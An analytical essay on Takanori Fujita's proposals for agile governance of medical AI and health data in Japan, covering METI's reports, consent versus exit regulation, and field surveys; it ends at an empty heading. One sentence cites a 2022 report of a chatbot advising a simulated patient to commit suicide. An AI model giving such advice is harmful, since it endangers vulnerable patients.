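# Takanori Fujita's case for agile governance of AI

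## Takanori Fujita, Society 5.0 and the idea of agile governance

Takanori Fujita is a Japanese legal scholar who works on the rules for medical data, medical AI and online care. He graduated from the University of Tokyo in medicine in 2006 and in law in 2011. He later led the healthcare data project at the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan and advised the health ministry. He joined the Tokyo Foundation, a policy research institute, in 2024 and is a Senior Fellow there, according to its profile *Takanori Fujita* (updated August 2025). He is also a specially appointed associate professor of health policy at Keio University's medical school. Ema, Nagakura and Fujita (2020) proposed a scheme for sorting medical AI systems into types as a way to build trust in them. Fujita also sat earlier on the government's expert panel for COCOA, Japan's COVID-19 contact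 app.

Fujita wants the law of digital medicine to follow agile governance, a repeated cycle of setting goals, acting, evaluating and revising the rules, in which government, business and citizens all take part. A study group at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) developed the official Japanese version from 2019 onwards as part of Society 5.0, a national programme. Fujita applies this existing idea to hospitals and patients.

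### Society 5.0 and the trouble with older regulation

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's goal of a human-centred society that joins digital and physical systems to solve social problems and support growth. It entered official policy in 2016 with the fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan. The name presents it as the fifth stage of society, after hunting and gathering (1.0), farming (2.0), industry (3.0) and the information society (4.0).

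A hospital illustrates the step from Society 4.0 to Society 5.0. In the information society a hospital stored its X-rays electronically, but a doctor still read them and decided what to do. In Society 5.0 software marks the areas that look diseased, and it may draw on data from the patient's home or from other clinics. The planners hoped to use this combined data to catch illness early and direct patients to the right institution, which matters in a country with an ageing population and few people in its rural districts. As a result, software now takes part in decisions that only people used to make.

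Under older regulation, government divided the economy into industries, set detailed duties for each, inspected from time to time and punished violations. METI argued in its first report, *Governance Innovation: Redesigning Law and Architecture for Society 5.0* (July 2020), that this worked while technology changed slowly, people made all the decisions and business mostly stayed within national borders.

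Part of the difficulty is that technology changes faster than legislatures amend statutes, which scholars call the pacing problem. Noriyuki Yanagawa, the University of Tokyo economist who chaired the study group, suspected that the problem is severe in Japan because of "a strong mindset of making and revising laws without committing any mistakes". The group's later examples are less decisive than they look, because law trailed technology long before software. A petrol car ran in Germany in 1886, and a traffic law followed only in 1909. But products now reach everybody faster. The iPhone appeared in 2007, and within about fifteen years more than 80% of the public owned a smartphone.

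The other part is prediction, and here the case is stronger. A system that learns from data can change its behaviour after a regulator has approved it, and several systems together can produce results that no designer intended. The study group's example was pricing software. If several shops each use an algorithm that maximises profit, the algorithms can react to one another until all the shops charge more than any would have charged alone. Consumers then pay cartel prices even though nobody agreed to form a cartel, and a court would struggle to say which designer had been negligent. Amending statutes faster would not solve this, because parliament would still not know what to write.

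Companies also know far more about their own systems than officials do. Yanagawa conceded that bank regulators have faced this problem for years, but he thought digital technology had spread it to many more fields.

### The kinds of rules

The argument relies on distinctions between hard law, soft law and co-regulation. Hard law consists of binding statutes and regulations that the state can enforce. Soft law consists of guidelines, principles and standards that carry no legal penalty of their own. Under co-regulation, law sets the framework, and industry or professional bodies write the detailed rules under public oversight. METI's example is the Sharing Economy Association, Japan, a trade body that certifies sharing services under rules it based on government guidelines. The example is a loose fit because the framework comes from guidelines rather than a statute.

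The other distinction is between rule-based regulation, which prescribes or forbids specific conduct in advance, and goal-based regulation, which sets the result and leaves the means to the regulated party. Japan's law on high-pressure gas has moved from the first towards the second. In principle, a plant must shut down once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, plants that use new sensing technology and have an advanced risk management system can qualify to run for up to eight years without stopping. They must still carry out inspections but have more freedom in how they do so.

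In METI's scheme for goal-based regulation, hard law sets binding goals, and soft law offers companies guidance on how they might reach them. Goal-based regulation is therefore distinct from soft law, though the two are easy to confuse.

### From goal-based law to a cycle

The 2020 report made three main proposals. Legislators should move from rule-based to goal-based regulation, and companies and others should help write non-binding standards that translate legal goals into something an engineer can build. Companies should "comply and explain", which means meeting the goal and showing the public how they met it. Checks would range from self-assessment to external audit, depending on the risk. Enforcement should rely more on incentives. After an accident involving AI, for example, the authorities would reward a company for helping investigators find the cause, rather than look for one person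 to blame.

George Shishido, the law professor who served as vice chair, wrote in his preface that the group aimed to do more than ease regulation. He expected civil law, criminal law and the courts to matter more as the role of industry-specific statutes shrank. His point matters because both critics and admirers can mistake the programme for simple deregulation.

The weakness of the accountability proposal is that a company can explain itself without changing anything. METI later cited its own survey on Japan's corporate governance code, which had asked companies to comply or explain. Of the companies that answered, 28% admitted that they complied only formally and had yet to put some measures into practice. METI took this as a reason to ask for both compliance and explanation, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that explanations will achieve much unless someone checks them.

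In the second report, *Governance Innovation Ver. 2: A Guide to Designing and Implementing Agile Governance* (July 2021), METI's study group argued that goals also change, whereas goal-based regulation assumes that legislators can set a fixed goal. The group placed happiness and liberty at the top as ultimate goals, values such as human rights and economic growth below them, and concrete objectives such as privacy or fair competition at the bottom. The lower the goal, the more people disagree about what it requires and the more often it conflicts with another goal. For instance, publishing more about how a system handles personal data may expose personal data.

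Agile governance was the group's answer. The cycle runs as follows, and any organisation, public or private, can run it.

1. Analyse conditions and risks. The organisation works out whom its system affects, what could go wrong and what is changing around it, including the law.
2. Set goals. It states what the system should achieve and strikes a balance where goals conflict.
3. Design the system. "System" covers the technology, the rules for its use and the people in charge, down to the department that handles complaints.
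4. Operate it. The organisation monitors results, in real time where it can, tells the people affected about the goals and the risks, and offers a remedy to anyone harmed.
5. Evaluate. The organisation checks whether the system has met its goals. If it has not, the organisation goes back to step 3.
6. Look outward again. It asks whether conditions or risks have changed so much that the goals no longer fit. If they have, it goes back to step 2.

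Steps 3 to 5 form an inner loop, the plan, do, check, act cycle familiar to factory managers. The sixth step closes the outer loop, which distinguishes the model from ordinary quality control. Suppose that a hospital buys software to mark tumours on X-rays, with the goal of missing very few. If the software misses too many in older patients, the hospital uses the inner loop to correct the problem by retraining it or adding a second reader. Suppose instead that the software performs so well that the radiologists stop looking closely. The software still meets its goal, but the goal was wrong, because the hospital should have been measuring the doctor and the software together. The hospital would discover this only through the outer loop.

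### Who does what

The third report, METI's *Agile Governance Update* (2022), covered how to put the model into practice. Businesses have the central role because they build the systems and hold the information. They analyse risks, set goals for their services, help to write rules and answer for the results. Government brings the parties together, designs incentives and builds shared foundations such as digital identity, rather than writing the rules alone. Citizens state their values, judge the results and take part in decisions, whereas in the older model they mostly received services.

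Somebody must also decide which tasks fall to law, to companies or to the market, a job the study group called "governance of governance". In its example, regulation sets the level of the goal, companies choose the methods, and customers and citizens keep assessing what the companies do.

A statute on large digital platforms, in force since 2021, illustrates this approach in practice. It requires the platforms it covers to disclose their trading terms, set up their own procedures for fair dealing and send the government a self-assessment. The minister reviews the assessment after hearing from business partners, consumers and academics, and publishes the result. The platform is then expected to improve. METI carried out the first such review in December 2022. The whole cycle is based on a statute, so it is not an example of soft law alone.

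METI still expected constitutional values to develop slowly, through long public deliberation, and wanted the fast cycles to run at a lower level, around particular services. It also accepted that detailed rules may suit activities with an extremely high risk of accidents, such as nuclear power plants, but did not say where that category ends. Medicine is hard to place, since a faulty diagnostic system can kill, though seldom on the scale of a reactor accident.

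Citizens are the weakest of the three parties, as METI partly acknowledges. People in Japan can already comment on draft policies and request official documents, but the study group judged that this had not influenced the administration enough. It offered modest remedies, including an online platform for public participation that the city of Kakogawa adopted in 2020. The model also needs companies that adapt quickly, but Japan came 62nd of 63 economies for business agility in a 2022 ranking by the Swiss business school IMD.

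The study group returned to incentives in a fourth report, METI's *Governance Innovation Ver.4* (2025). Some members argued that existing regulation, punishment and liability hinder agile governance because they are based on the assumption that somebody can define correct conduct beforehand. Their example was driver assistance. Drivers pay less attention when a machine does most of the driving, and people are poor at catching rare events even after training. Punishing the inattentive driver may therefore fail to address the cause of the accident, while putting all the blame on the manufacturer could deter companies from building such systems.

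The group's solution was strict liability with an exemption. A company would pay for the harm its system caused whether or not it had been careless, which would give it a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed. It would be exempt only if nobody had known of the risk and the company had missed it despite a proper search. Insurance would cover known risks and a collective fund the unknown ones. Some members also favoured deferred prosecution, under which prosecutors hold off if a company admits the facts, cooperates, pays and repairs the fault. All of this needs rather demanding legislation, and after six years of work on flexible rules, the study group had concluded that such rules depend on a good deal of binding law.

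### Whose idea it is

Oberlaender, in *Japan's Developing Agile Governance* (2026), reads the four reports as statements of a national vision of technology as much as technical advice. He finds four strands in them: human-centred innovation, regulation that adapts to risk, partnership between state and business, and alignment with international norms. In his account, METI adapted the international language of trustworthy AI to favour flexibility and industrial competitiveness, and the reports helped prepare the way for Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act, which carries no penalties. He also sees an unresolved conflict in the reports between rules that can change and rules that people can rely on. This conflict is serious in medicine, where the promise of a better rule later is little help to a hospital that must decide today whether it may share a patient's record.

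The study group produced the reports with METI officials, above all Hiroki Habuka, who led the 2020 project and was lead author in 2021 and 2022. He also explained the model abroad, for instance in *Governance for Society 5.0*, an interview with Governance Matters. By the end of 2022 he had moved to Kyoto University and headed a company called Smart Governance, and he was a member of the study group, according to METI's minutes of its eighteenth meeting (2022).

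Fujita is not listed among the experts in the first three reports, but he worked at a World Economic Forum centre that METI helped to found. The centre dealt with both agile governance and healthcare, and its head attended the study group as an observer. The idea could plausibly have reached Fujita through the centre, though that does not make him one of its authors.

The lists also have no representative of a hospital, a medical school or a patients' group among their many lawyers, economists, engineers and company executives. The reports use medicine as a source of examples, but give only passing attention to the questions that occupy a health lawyer, such as what a patient's consent is worth once their data have been passed on. Fujita's work centres on these questions. His research programme at the Tokyo Foundation, *Talent development for local healthcare DX*, proposes to answer them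 with what he calls exit regulation, or control at the point where data are used.

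## Fujita's argument: revisable rules, checks on use and shared rule-making

Fujita's case for exit regulation is one step in a longer argument. He set out that argument most fully with five colleagues at the Tokyo Foundation in *地域に根ざした医療DXの実装に向けた人材開発に関する政策提言*, a set of policy proposals on digital medicine in Japan's regions that followed a year of research ending in March 2025. The proposals start from a shortage of health and welfare workers, of whom Japan will need about 10.7 million by 2040 and can expect to have about 9.7 million. Fujita, Kubota and colleagues think that online consultations, shared records and AI could cover part of the gap, but that current law is poorly suited to them.

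They accept that statute must supply a common framework but argue that statute alone cannot keep up with the technology. This is the pacing problem again, which they assert more than they demonstrate. Their more detailed evidence concerns the consent requirement, where the problem is less about speed than about putting the control in the wrong place.

### From consent to control over use

Under Japan's privacy law, an organisation usually needs a patient's consent before it collects medical information or passes it on. Fujita calls this entry regulation (入口規制) because it applies at the point where data are collected. Fujita and colleagues object that obtaining and recording consent takes staff time, that the quality of the explanation varies, and that the consent requirement makes it hard to use the data later for research or policy. They write that consent procedures delayed both research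 and policy during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Some of the burden may come from guidance rather than the law itself. In 2020 the health ministry circulated sample consent procedures for the regional networks through which hospitals and clinics share records. Fujita and his colleagues suspect that clinics read the samples as demanding fresh consent for each course of treatment, which the law does not necessarily require. If so, soft law made the problem worse, which is a difficulty for those who expect guidelines to make the system flexible.

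Exit regulation (出口規制) instead controls data at the point of use. Suppose surgeons want to compare complication rates across fifty hospitals. Under entry regulation, each hospital asks each patient for consent, and patients who have moved away or developed dementia tend to drop out of the study, which may distort the result. Under exit regulation, the hospitals can supply the records without asking, but an independent committee first examines the purpose and the risk to privacy. The surgeons may use the data only for that purpose, and an auditor can check who viewed which records. Finland has a system of this kind, in which a single agency, Findata, reviews applications to reuse health records and grants permits.

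Fujita and colleagues would drop consent for registration in regional record networks, and would not always require it for databases with a clear public benefit, such as the surgical societies' national register of operations. They also prefer the European Commission's first draft of the European Health Data Space, a law on sharing health records, to the version the EU adopted in 2025. The draft would have allowed research on de-identified records without consent. The final law lets patients opt out. They regard this as a compromise and would like Japan to rely on risk assessment instead of a simple opt-out.

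This step in the argument is the most open to challenge. A patient who objects to a particular use can leave an opt-out system, but under the Japanese proposal the committee's judgement may replace the patient's. Fujita and colleagues want patients to hold and move their own records and local residents to have a say in reviews, but neither measure gives patients a right to refuse.

Fujita and colleagues find support for exit regulation in the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, revised in 2024. It permits secondary research on stored data without consent if consent is impossible or impracticable to obtain and an ethics committee approves. This does leave room for exit regulation, but the declaration treats research without consent as an exception, while Fujita and colleagues would make it ordinary practice for many uses.

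Exit regulation also needs a credible deterrent to misuse. The team calls for penalties but considers it too early for administrative fines or for lawsuits by organisations seeking injunctions and redress on behalf of victims. If the legislature relaxed consent requirements first and added sanctions years later, patients would have neither strict consent rules nor sanctions to protect them in the meantime.

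The government has since proposed to do both together. On 7 April 2026 the Cabinet approved a bill to amend the privacy law that would add exceptions to consent and introduce administrative fines, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). One Asia Lawyers explain that consent would no longer be necessary where a use clearly does not go against the person's wishes or harm their interests, and the bill would relax the conditions for public health uses. It would also count hospitals and clinics among academic research institutions. Fujita and colleagues had welcomed all these changes when the privacy regulator suggested them in early 2025, though they warned that the label "academic research" should not by itself justify a looser standard. Ochiai (2026), in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*, places the bill in a wider set of measures that the Diet or the Cabinet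 approved within five months. These reforms move in the direction Fujita wants, but that does not show that he caused them. Others also use his vocabulary, and the Japan Research Institute's *医療データの利活用促進に関する提言のポイント* (2023) had already urged a shift from entry to exit regulation for medical data.

### An earlier and stricter version

Fujita had worked on the same problem at the World Economic Forum's centre in Japan. The Forum's *APPA* (2020) introduced Authorized Public Purpose Access, a model for using data for specific public purposes that society has agreed on. Fujita's Tokyo Foundation profile lists this white paper and its sequel among his publications. Under the definition repeated in the Forum's *Resetting Data Governance* (2021), the model protects rights through "processes that do not rely exclusively on explicit, individual consent".

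The Forum's team thought existing systems favoured one of three parties: the person whose data it is, the organisation that holds the data, or the public. Their model was meant to balance all three. A proposed use of the data must pass three tests in order.

1. True public interest. The applicant defines the purpose, shows that it is necessary and feasible, and shows that the public will benefit.
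2. Reasonable means. The method suits the purpose, the applicant is open about it and answerable for it, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks for the people concerned and for the data holders.
3. Social agreement. The public supports both the purpose and the means, through a democratic process.

A use that has neither suitable consent nor a place on an agreed list would be assessed against these criteria and reviewed by an authorised third party, such as a research ethics board. The World Economic Forum paper rules out any use that fails the principles, and denies that the model is a way to evade consent. It also concedes that there is no agreed definition of "public interest", though people may agree on particular goals, such as controlling an epidemic.

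The later proposals weaken the third test. In 2021, public agreement was a condition of using the data at all, but by 2025 Fujita and his new colleagues described third-party review as desirable and residents' views as important. They also added a useful device, a value and privacy impact assessment, which organisers tried in part at the 2025 Osaka Expo. It covers what people stand to gain in return for the risk to their privacy, whereas an ordinary privacy assessment covers only the risk.

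### Who writes the rules

An outside body that judges how people use data and AI needs standards. Fujita and colleagues propose setting them through co-regulation, which combines top-down law with guidelines from hospitals, professional societies and companies. They argue that medicine already works this way, and they take the clinical guideline as their model.

A medical society reviews the evidence on a condition such as high blood pressure and publishes a guideline recommending treatments. A doctor who departs from the guideline does not break the law. But if a patient is harmed and sues, the court refers to the guideline as the standard procedure when deciding what a competent doctor would have done. The guideline therefore has practical force without being legally binding, and the society can revise it without waiting for parliament.

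Clinical guidelines have force because the law of negligence imposes a binding duty of care, which courts have long experience in applying. Guidelines in digital medicine have less of this legal support. Fujita and colleagues themselves point out that Japanese case law has no clear standard for dividing the blame if one hospital enters a wrong allergy in a shared record and a doctor elsewhere relies on it. A guideline on shared records could help a court develop such a standard, but until then a hospital that ignores the guideline cannot tell what it risks.

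Co-regulation needs companies' knowledge, but the public oversight has to come from someone else. Innervision (2026) describes a voluntary guide to generative AI for healthcare businesses, written by the Japan Digital Health Alliance, an industry body of about 100 drug makers, device makers and technology companies. Fujita and colleagues hope that guides like this will, after review, become part of co-regulation. Something similar may be happening at Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body that has issued a guide to evaluating the safety of healthcare AI. Inoue and Kazama presented that guide at a Tokyo Foundation seminar (*AISI『ヘルスケア領域におけるAIセーフティ評価観点ガイド』の策定とその意義*, 2026). Both work for Ubie, a company that makes AI for taking patients' histories, and one of them chairs the alliance's committee on trustworthy AI.

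The Tokyo Foundation's *Three proposals for the use of generative AI in the medical field* (2024) came out of Fujita's research programme and supplied much of the later text on generative AI. It follows the World Health Organization in separating the rules needed for government, businesses and users.

The government would be responsible mostly for hard law. It would reconsider how the statutes on medical devices and medical practice treat AI, and decide whether developers may train systems on public health databases. The proposals focus in particular on Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act, which reserves medical practice to doctors, and include a prediction that the present understanding of AI's place under it will not last. Companies would work under the reviewed industry guides, and the existing controls on advertising for health foods and cosmetics might be a model for AI products.

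Users include patients as well as doctors. Many organisations banned ChatGPT when it appeared, but the Tokyo Foundation proposals call a ban practically impossible and favour teaching safe use. Patients may learn a lot from a chatbot or act on a wrong answer, so the rules for users have to protect them too.

### Keeping the rules current

The last step is agile governance, which Fujita and colleagues define as a framework for revising rules as circumstances change. They think it can allow even a high-risk field such as healthcare to adopt new technology. They would publish guidelines in digital form, use generative AI to analyse them and help update them, and involve patients' groups in writing and monitoring them alongside government, hospitals and companies. But their definition is much less detailed than METI's six-step cycle, and it doesn't specify what should trigger a revision or who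 makes the final decision on it.

The classification of medical AI that Fujita proposed earlier with Arisa Ema and Katsue Nagakura gives a better idea of what a revisable standard looks like. It grew out of seminars in 2019 with doctors, developers and officials, and it sorts systems by how people use them.

| Type | What the system does | The doctor's part |
|---|---|---|
| A | Helps to collect and enter patient information | Makes the clinical judgements |
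| B | Gives a second opinion | Reads the case first |
| C | Analyses the case first | Interprets the result and treats |
| D | Guides a doctor who is not a specialist in the field | Treats with the system's support |
| E | Diagnoses in a set place, such as a pharmacy | None, though other health staff are present |
| F | Diagnoses anywhere, for instance through a phone | None |

The same software can belong to different types. A program that checks an endoscopy for cancers the doctor overlooked is type B, but one that points out cancers during the examination is type C, even if the two are equally accurate. A type B program can be useful without being very accurate, because the doctor has already looked. Like exit regulation of data, this classification of AI is based on the idea that the risk depends on the use.

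Ema and two colleagues chose the word "types" over "levels", the term used for self-driving cars, because medical staff told them that the scheme should not point towards full automation for now. The health ministry had stated in a December 2018 notice that AI only supports a doctor, who makes the final decision, so Japan did not allow types D to F. Ema and colleagues nonetheless thought that patient-centred medicine would eventually need these types, and asked for a review of the system. They expected type B to be transitional, and wrote that the types would need revision as technology, institutions and users' needs changed.

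### The price of flexibility

A rule that fits today's technology and can change tomorrow is harder to know in advance and harder to enforce. METI's speed limit example illustrates this tradeoff. A goal-based law would cap the driver's risk of an accident instead of the speed. As a hypothetical example, it might replace a 60 km/h limit with a goal of at most one injury accident per million kilometres.

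The speed limit is crude, since it forbids 65 km/h on an empty road and allows 55 km/h in fog. But the driver always knows whether she is obeying it, and a police officer can check with one radar reading, which also determines the fine.

The accident goal matches the danger more closely, and it would still make sense if better sensors made higher speeds safe. But nobody can measure an accident rate by watching a car pass. A driver would have to go about 3 million kilometres without an accident to show with 95% confidence that she met the goal, which would take 300 years at 10,000 kilometres a year. The goal is therefore practical only for someone who runs many vehicles.

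Suppose a company's self-driving fleet covers 10 million kilometres in a year, a distance for which the goal allows ten accidents on average. If the fleet has four or fewer, the company has shown with the same confidence that it meets the goal. If it has seven, it looks compliant, but a fleet exactly at the limit would have seven or fewer in more than one year in five. A new company that has driven only a million kilometres could not prove compliance even if it had no accidents.

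The company must do the measuring, because it has the driving logs, and a regulator or outside auditor must check that it counted every accident. The law must also set out in advance what happens if the company fails to meet the standard, perhaps an order to slow the vehicles down, then a fine, then the loss of the licence. These sanctions all come after people have been hurt, whereas a speeding fine can come before. METI's example is attractive on paper, but it requires much more administration than a radar reading.

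The same test applies to software that marks tumours on X-rays and is updated by its maker after approval. The equivalent of the speed limit is a rule that freezes the approved version. Hospitals then know what they are using, and an inspector only has to compare version numbers, but a known fault remains until the regulator approves the repair. A goal might instead require the software to miss no more than 5% of cancers, before and after every update.

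If a hospital's X-rays include 50 cancers a year, software that misses 5% of them, the most the goal allows, would miss two or three. If a bad update doubled the miss rate to 10%, the software would miss about five. But software at the 5% limit would also miss five or more in about one year in ten, so the hospital could not easily tell a bad update from bad luck. After such an update, twenty hospitals of this size together would see about 100 misses instead of the expected 50, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

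To count those misses, the hospitals would have to link each X-ray to a later diagnosis, often from another clinic and sometimes months afterwards. If each transfer of a record needed fresh consent, the count would be incomplete. Goal-based regulation of diagnostic AI therefore needs the flow of data that Fujita's other proposal, exit regulation, is supposed to allow. Fujita and colleagues do ask for audits of misdiagnosis as part of exit regulation.

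Waiting for the count would still leave patients exposed for months. A sensible regulator would also require each update to pass a test on a secret set of X-rays with known diagnoses before release. If an update later failed in practice, the maker would restore the old version and hospitals would recheck the X-rays that the faulty one had read. So the flexible system would need a fixed test at the start, an independent body to run it and a legal power to withdraw the product.

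### Where guidelines are not enough

Fujita's position leaves room for this. He and his colleagues warn that excessive regulation of generative AI may hinder innovation when hospitals have barely begun to use it. In the same passage, they write that Japan's reliance on guidelines lacks force and that the risk to patients makes some regulation necessary. As an example of that risk, they cite a 2022 report of a chatbot that advised a simulated patient to commit suicide. Their warning about innovation, which rests partly on a January 2024 survey, weakens as use spreads, but their criticism of guidelines still applies. They do not say how much risk would justify replacing a guideline with a binding rule, which is what a legislator would most need to know.

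They are more definite about the clinician's role. They propose that guidelines on generative AI rest on safety, explainability and human responsibility, and require a doctor or care professional to make the final check. A guideline cannot create such a duty by itself, so presumably a statute or the courts would have to back it. The requirement also excludes types E and F, in which no doctor takes part, although Fujita asked in 2020 for reforms that would consider them. A regulator could reconcile the two positions by requiring the check now and relaxing it for particular uses as evidence accumulates, which would be a fairly strict form of agile governance.

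Fujita and colleagues treat AI related to bioterrorism separately. They compare it to lethal autonomous weapons as a direct risk to life. They call for careful international discussion but propose no treaty or prohibition. However, revising rules after failures depends on surviving those failures, and a released pathogen cannot be withdrawn the way a hospital can withdraw a faulty update.

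## What surveys and field studies in Japanese healthcare show

Nobody appears to have tested Fujita's argument directly by comparing what happens to patients under agile rules and under fixed ones. The existing research covers narrower questions, such as whether people accept medical AI, what rules they want for it, and what hospitals do with the guidelines they receive.

### Trust in medical AI

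Fujita helped carry out one of the earlier studies. Yokoi, Eguchi and colleagues (2020) asked 415 people online to imagine a medical examination after which either a doctor or an AI system prescribed medicine. People trusted the AI system less than the doctor, even when it had learned which treatment they wanted and suggested it. The scenario was extreme for Japan, where the health ministry had already ruled that a doctor must make the final decision. The study was also done before ChatGPT, when few people had asked a machine about their health.

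Later results are more mixed. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, describes an experiment in which people read medical answers written by doctors or by a language model. They could not tell which was which and preferred the model's answers. The two experiments are too different for a strict comparison, but people's distrust may depend partly on knowing that a machine is involved.

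The participants also rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. This is a problem for agile governance, which expects citizens to help judge results. Patients can say whether an explanation was clear or whether they felt respected, but they would have difficulty noticing that it was wrong.

In an American survey described in *Patient Trust in Medical AI*, 3,000 adults compared pairs of imaginary visits for a skin rash, which differed in the AI's performance, the presence of a clinician, the oversight arrangements and the information about training data. Accuracy mattered most. A clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing an AI-assisted visit by 18.4%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), and approval by a health authority also raised confidence. The finding about clinicians fits Fujita's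 demand that a doctor make the final check, but the finding about health authorities favours approval in advance, a rather traditional kind of regulation.

All of these studies measure acceptance, but learning whether a system is safe requires testing it on real cases. The AI Safety Institute's guide to evaluating healthcare AI may help with such tests, but it is not evidence that any product has passed one.

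### What companies and citizens want from regulation

The most detailed Japanese study of attitudes to regulation is the legal scholar Ogawa's *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* (2024). The electronics company NEC supported the research and was also one of the 13 companies he interviewed in early 2023. Nine others belonged to an electronics industry association, and three were medical start-ups. Ogawa had looked for smaller companies that had thought about how to divide responsibility for AI but found only medical ones, probably because they had already had to consider the question under medical device law.

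Seven companies supported rules that become stricter as the risk rises, and six warned that strong legislation could hold back innovation. Four wanted an outside body to certify that their systems were safe. These figures count only the companies that raised a point, so the others did not necessarily disagree. The medical start-ups talked mostly about their own products and contributed little to the totals.

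Four companies thought that legal standards for accuracy would be technically difficult to set and meet. Their objection matters in medicine, where a goal such as missing no more than 5% of cancers is an accuracy standard. Two companies accepted that products affecting safety might have to guarantee their accuracy, as they already do. Ogawa would put duties such as keeping records into law and leave most accuracy requirements to soft law, which suits general business software better than a program that reads X-rays.

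Ogawa also interviewed 12 citizens in groups, then ran an online survey of 1,000 adults under 70 who had at least heard of AI. All 12 interviewees agreed that the state should regulate AI without going too far. However, most of them were responding to a statement that combined rules to reassure the public with freedom for companies to innovate, which few people would be likely to oppose.

In the larger and more informative survey, each person considered two of four systems: one that detected cancer, one that screened job applicants, one that assessed loans and one that predicted reoffending. For each system, respondents chose how to make companies meet requirements such as ensuring adequate accuracy and reporting serious accidents.

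| Preferred method | Approximate share of answers |
|---|---|
| Law with penalties | 20–30% |
| State guidelines | 40% |
| Industry guidelines | 20% |
| Companies' own policies | 10% or less |
| No particular regulation | 10% or less |

State guidelines were the most popular choice, which gives some support to Japan's reliance on them. But when Ogawa asked why regulation was necessary, about 40% said companies would not comply without it. They may expect more from state guidelines, which carry no penalties, than the guidelines can achieve.

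Ogawa concludes that both citizens and companies widely accept stricter rules for higher risks. The evidence from citizens is weaker than this suggests. About 40% gave the harm from a wrong decision as a reason for regulation, but their preferred methods of regulation hardly changed across the four systems in the survey. All four were high-risk, so respondents had no chance to ask for lighter rules for a harmless product.

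For every system, including the one for detecting cancer, more than 70% of respondents thought that AI could assist but a person should make the final decision.

### Visits to the regional record networks

Fujita's complaint about consent comes largely from the regional record networks. Japan had 280 of them in 2024, according to the health ministry, which also notes that researchers have seldom studied the clinics and care homes that use them. Every year, the Japan Medical Association's research institute surveys the organisations that run the networks. In the institute's *ICT を利用した全国地域医療情報連携ネットワークの概況（2023 年度版）*, 渡部 (2024) found that only 41.1% of these organisations were satisfied with how far their network had achieved its purpose.

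Fujita and colleagues visited several of the areas in 2024 to find out why. They chose places with advanced projects or ties to the team, and varied their questions from one interview to the next. The accounts of Kibichuo and Chino come from co-authors Maki and Suda, who lead the digital projects there. The visits can therefore identify problems but not show how common they are, and they probably give a favourable picture of the projects.

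Sado is an island where 42% of the population is elderly. Its network has run since 2013 and holds the medical information of about 17,000 people. Pharmacists use it to manage medicines, and care managers use it to plan care. The people running it worried about operating costs, who would succeed them and how to use the data for other purposes.

In Chino, a system for sharing home care information had too few of the special terminals it required, and not many doctors had joined. Shinshu University, which leads a wider network in the same prefecture, complained that the consent procedure was cumbersome and wanted a simpler one. It also complained about the cost of its servers and said that hospitals and clinics that rarely looked up records saw little reason to take part.

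Chino also has an on-demand transport service that uses AI. Suda says it grew mainly because the city closed some bus routes, which left residents little choice but to switch. High use of the service is therefore weak evidence that residents like it.

The figure closest to a health result comes from Kibichuo, a rural town in Okayama Prefecture. Maki reports that sharing patient information electronically cut the average emergency transfer there from 20 minutes 50 seconds to 13 minutes 20 seconds, but he gives neither the number of transfers nor a comparison with places that lacked the system. He also found that explaining the town's app and its link to the government portal to an older resident took about an hour and a half. The town has four officials working part-time on digital projects, so it cannot do this very often.

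Fujita and colleagues conclude from the visits that shortages of people are a greater obstacle than technology, and that money is also a serious problem. Wider evidence supports their conclusions. When the health ministry examined 218 networks after criticism from the national auditors, it found that 79 had no income of their own, such as membership fees. In 59, only one institution was disclosing records to the others. Okayama's prefectural network closed in March 2023, and one in Saitama closed a year later.

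Consent therefore looks like one difficulty among several. Removing the consent requirement would save staff time, but regions would still have to pay for servers and persuade doctors to join. Exit regulation would also create new work, since somebody has to monitor how people use the records and respond to misuse. In the 2023 survey, only 51.4% of the regions that answered had measures for dealing with a data leak.

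### The consent guidance of 2020

The health ministry circulated sample consent procedures in March 2020, and their reception is a small test of soft law. Fujita and colleagues cite the medical association's 2021 survey, in which 96.4% of regions knew of this guidance, 60.1% thought it was a good method and 49.7% used it.

These percentages do not all have the same base. Fujita and colleagues word the 60.1% as a share of the regions that knew of the guidance, which would be about 58% of all regions. The 49.7% could be a share of those regions or of all regions, so actual use was probably between 48% and 50%. The number of answers may also have differed between questions, as it did in 2023, when 279 regions took part but only about 207 said whether they were satisfied.

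The guidance reached nearly everyone, but at most half of the regions followed it. Some of those may already have used a similar procedure, so the guidance may have changed even less. But the ministry had offered examples rather than a standard, so a region with a sound procedure of its own had no need to switch.

Fujita and colleagues suspect that regions misread the samples as requiring repeated consent, perhaps with a note in the electronic record each time. The law often doesn't require this, because a patient who seeks treatment gives implied consent to ordinary sharing of information for that treatment. Such a misreading is plausible, but the survey figures can't confirm it. About 38% of regions knew of the guidance but didn't consider it a good method, and a region could have reached that opinion after reading the guidance correctly.

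Yokohama's city government gave another explanation in 2018, writing that many networks asked for consent in advance because they feared lawsuits from patients who had never heard that their records would be shared. About nine in ten networks already used consent forms then, so the practice predates the guidance. If fear of lawsuits is the main reason, clearer samples would help only a little, and hospitals would want a statute that protects them. On this point, the evidence favours the part of Fujita's programme that relies on hard law.

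In the 2023 survey, some networks reported that they had since changed their practices, for example by adopting the ministry's samples or replacing separate consents with a single general one. But 渡部 (2025), in *ICT を利用した全国地域医療情報連携ネットワークの概況（2024 年度版）*, found that 94.2% of regions obtained patients' consent to take part, and that consent was slowly becoming more common. More than 90% of regions were also enrolling new patients every month. Most networks can evidently manage the work of obtaining consent, though these figures do not show how many patients they miss because of it.

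In March 2023 one of the ministry's working groups favoured a different arrangement for the national system, which would register key records without consent and ask patients for permission when a doctor wants to view them. Patients would give permission for all the records at once, at the card reader. They would decide about the use of their records rather than their collection, and they could still refuse, a right that Fujita's version of exit regulation does not guarantee. This was a plan, and the experience of the regional networks cannot show how well it would work.

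### How long a fault can last

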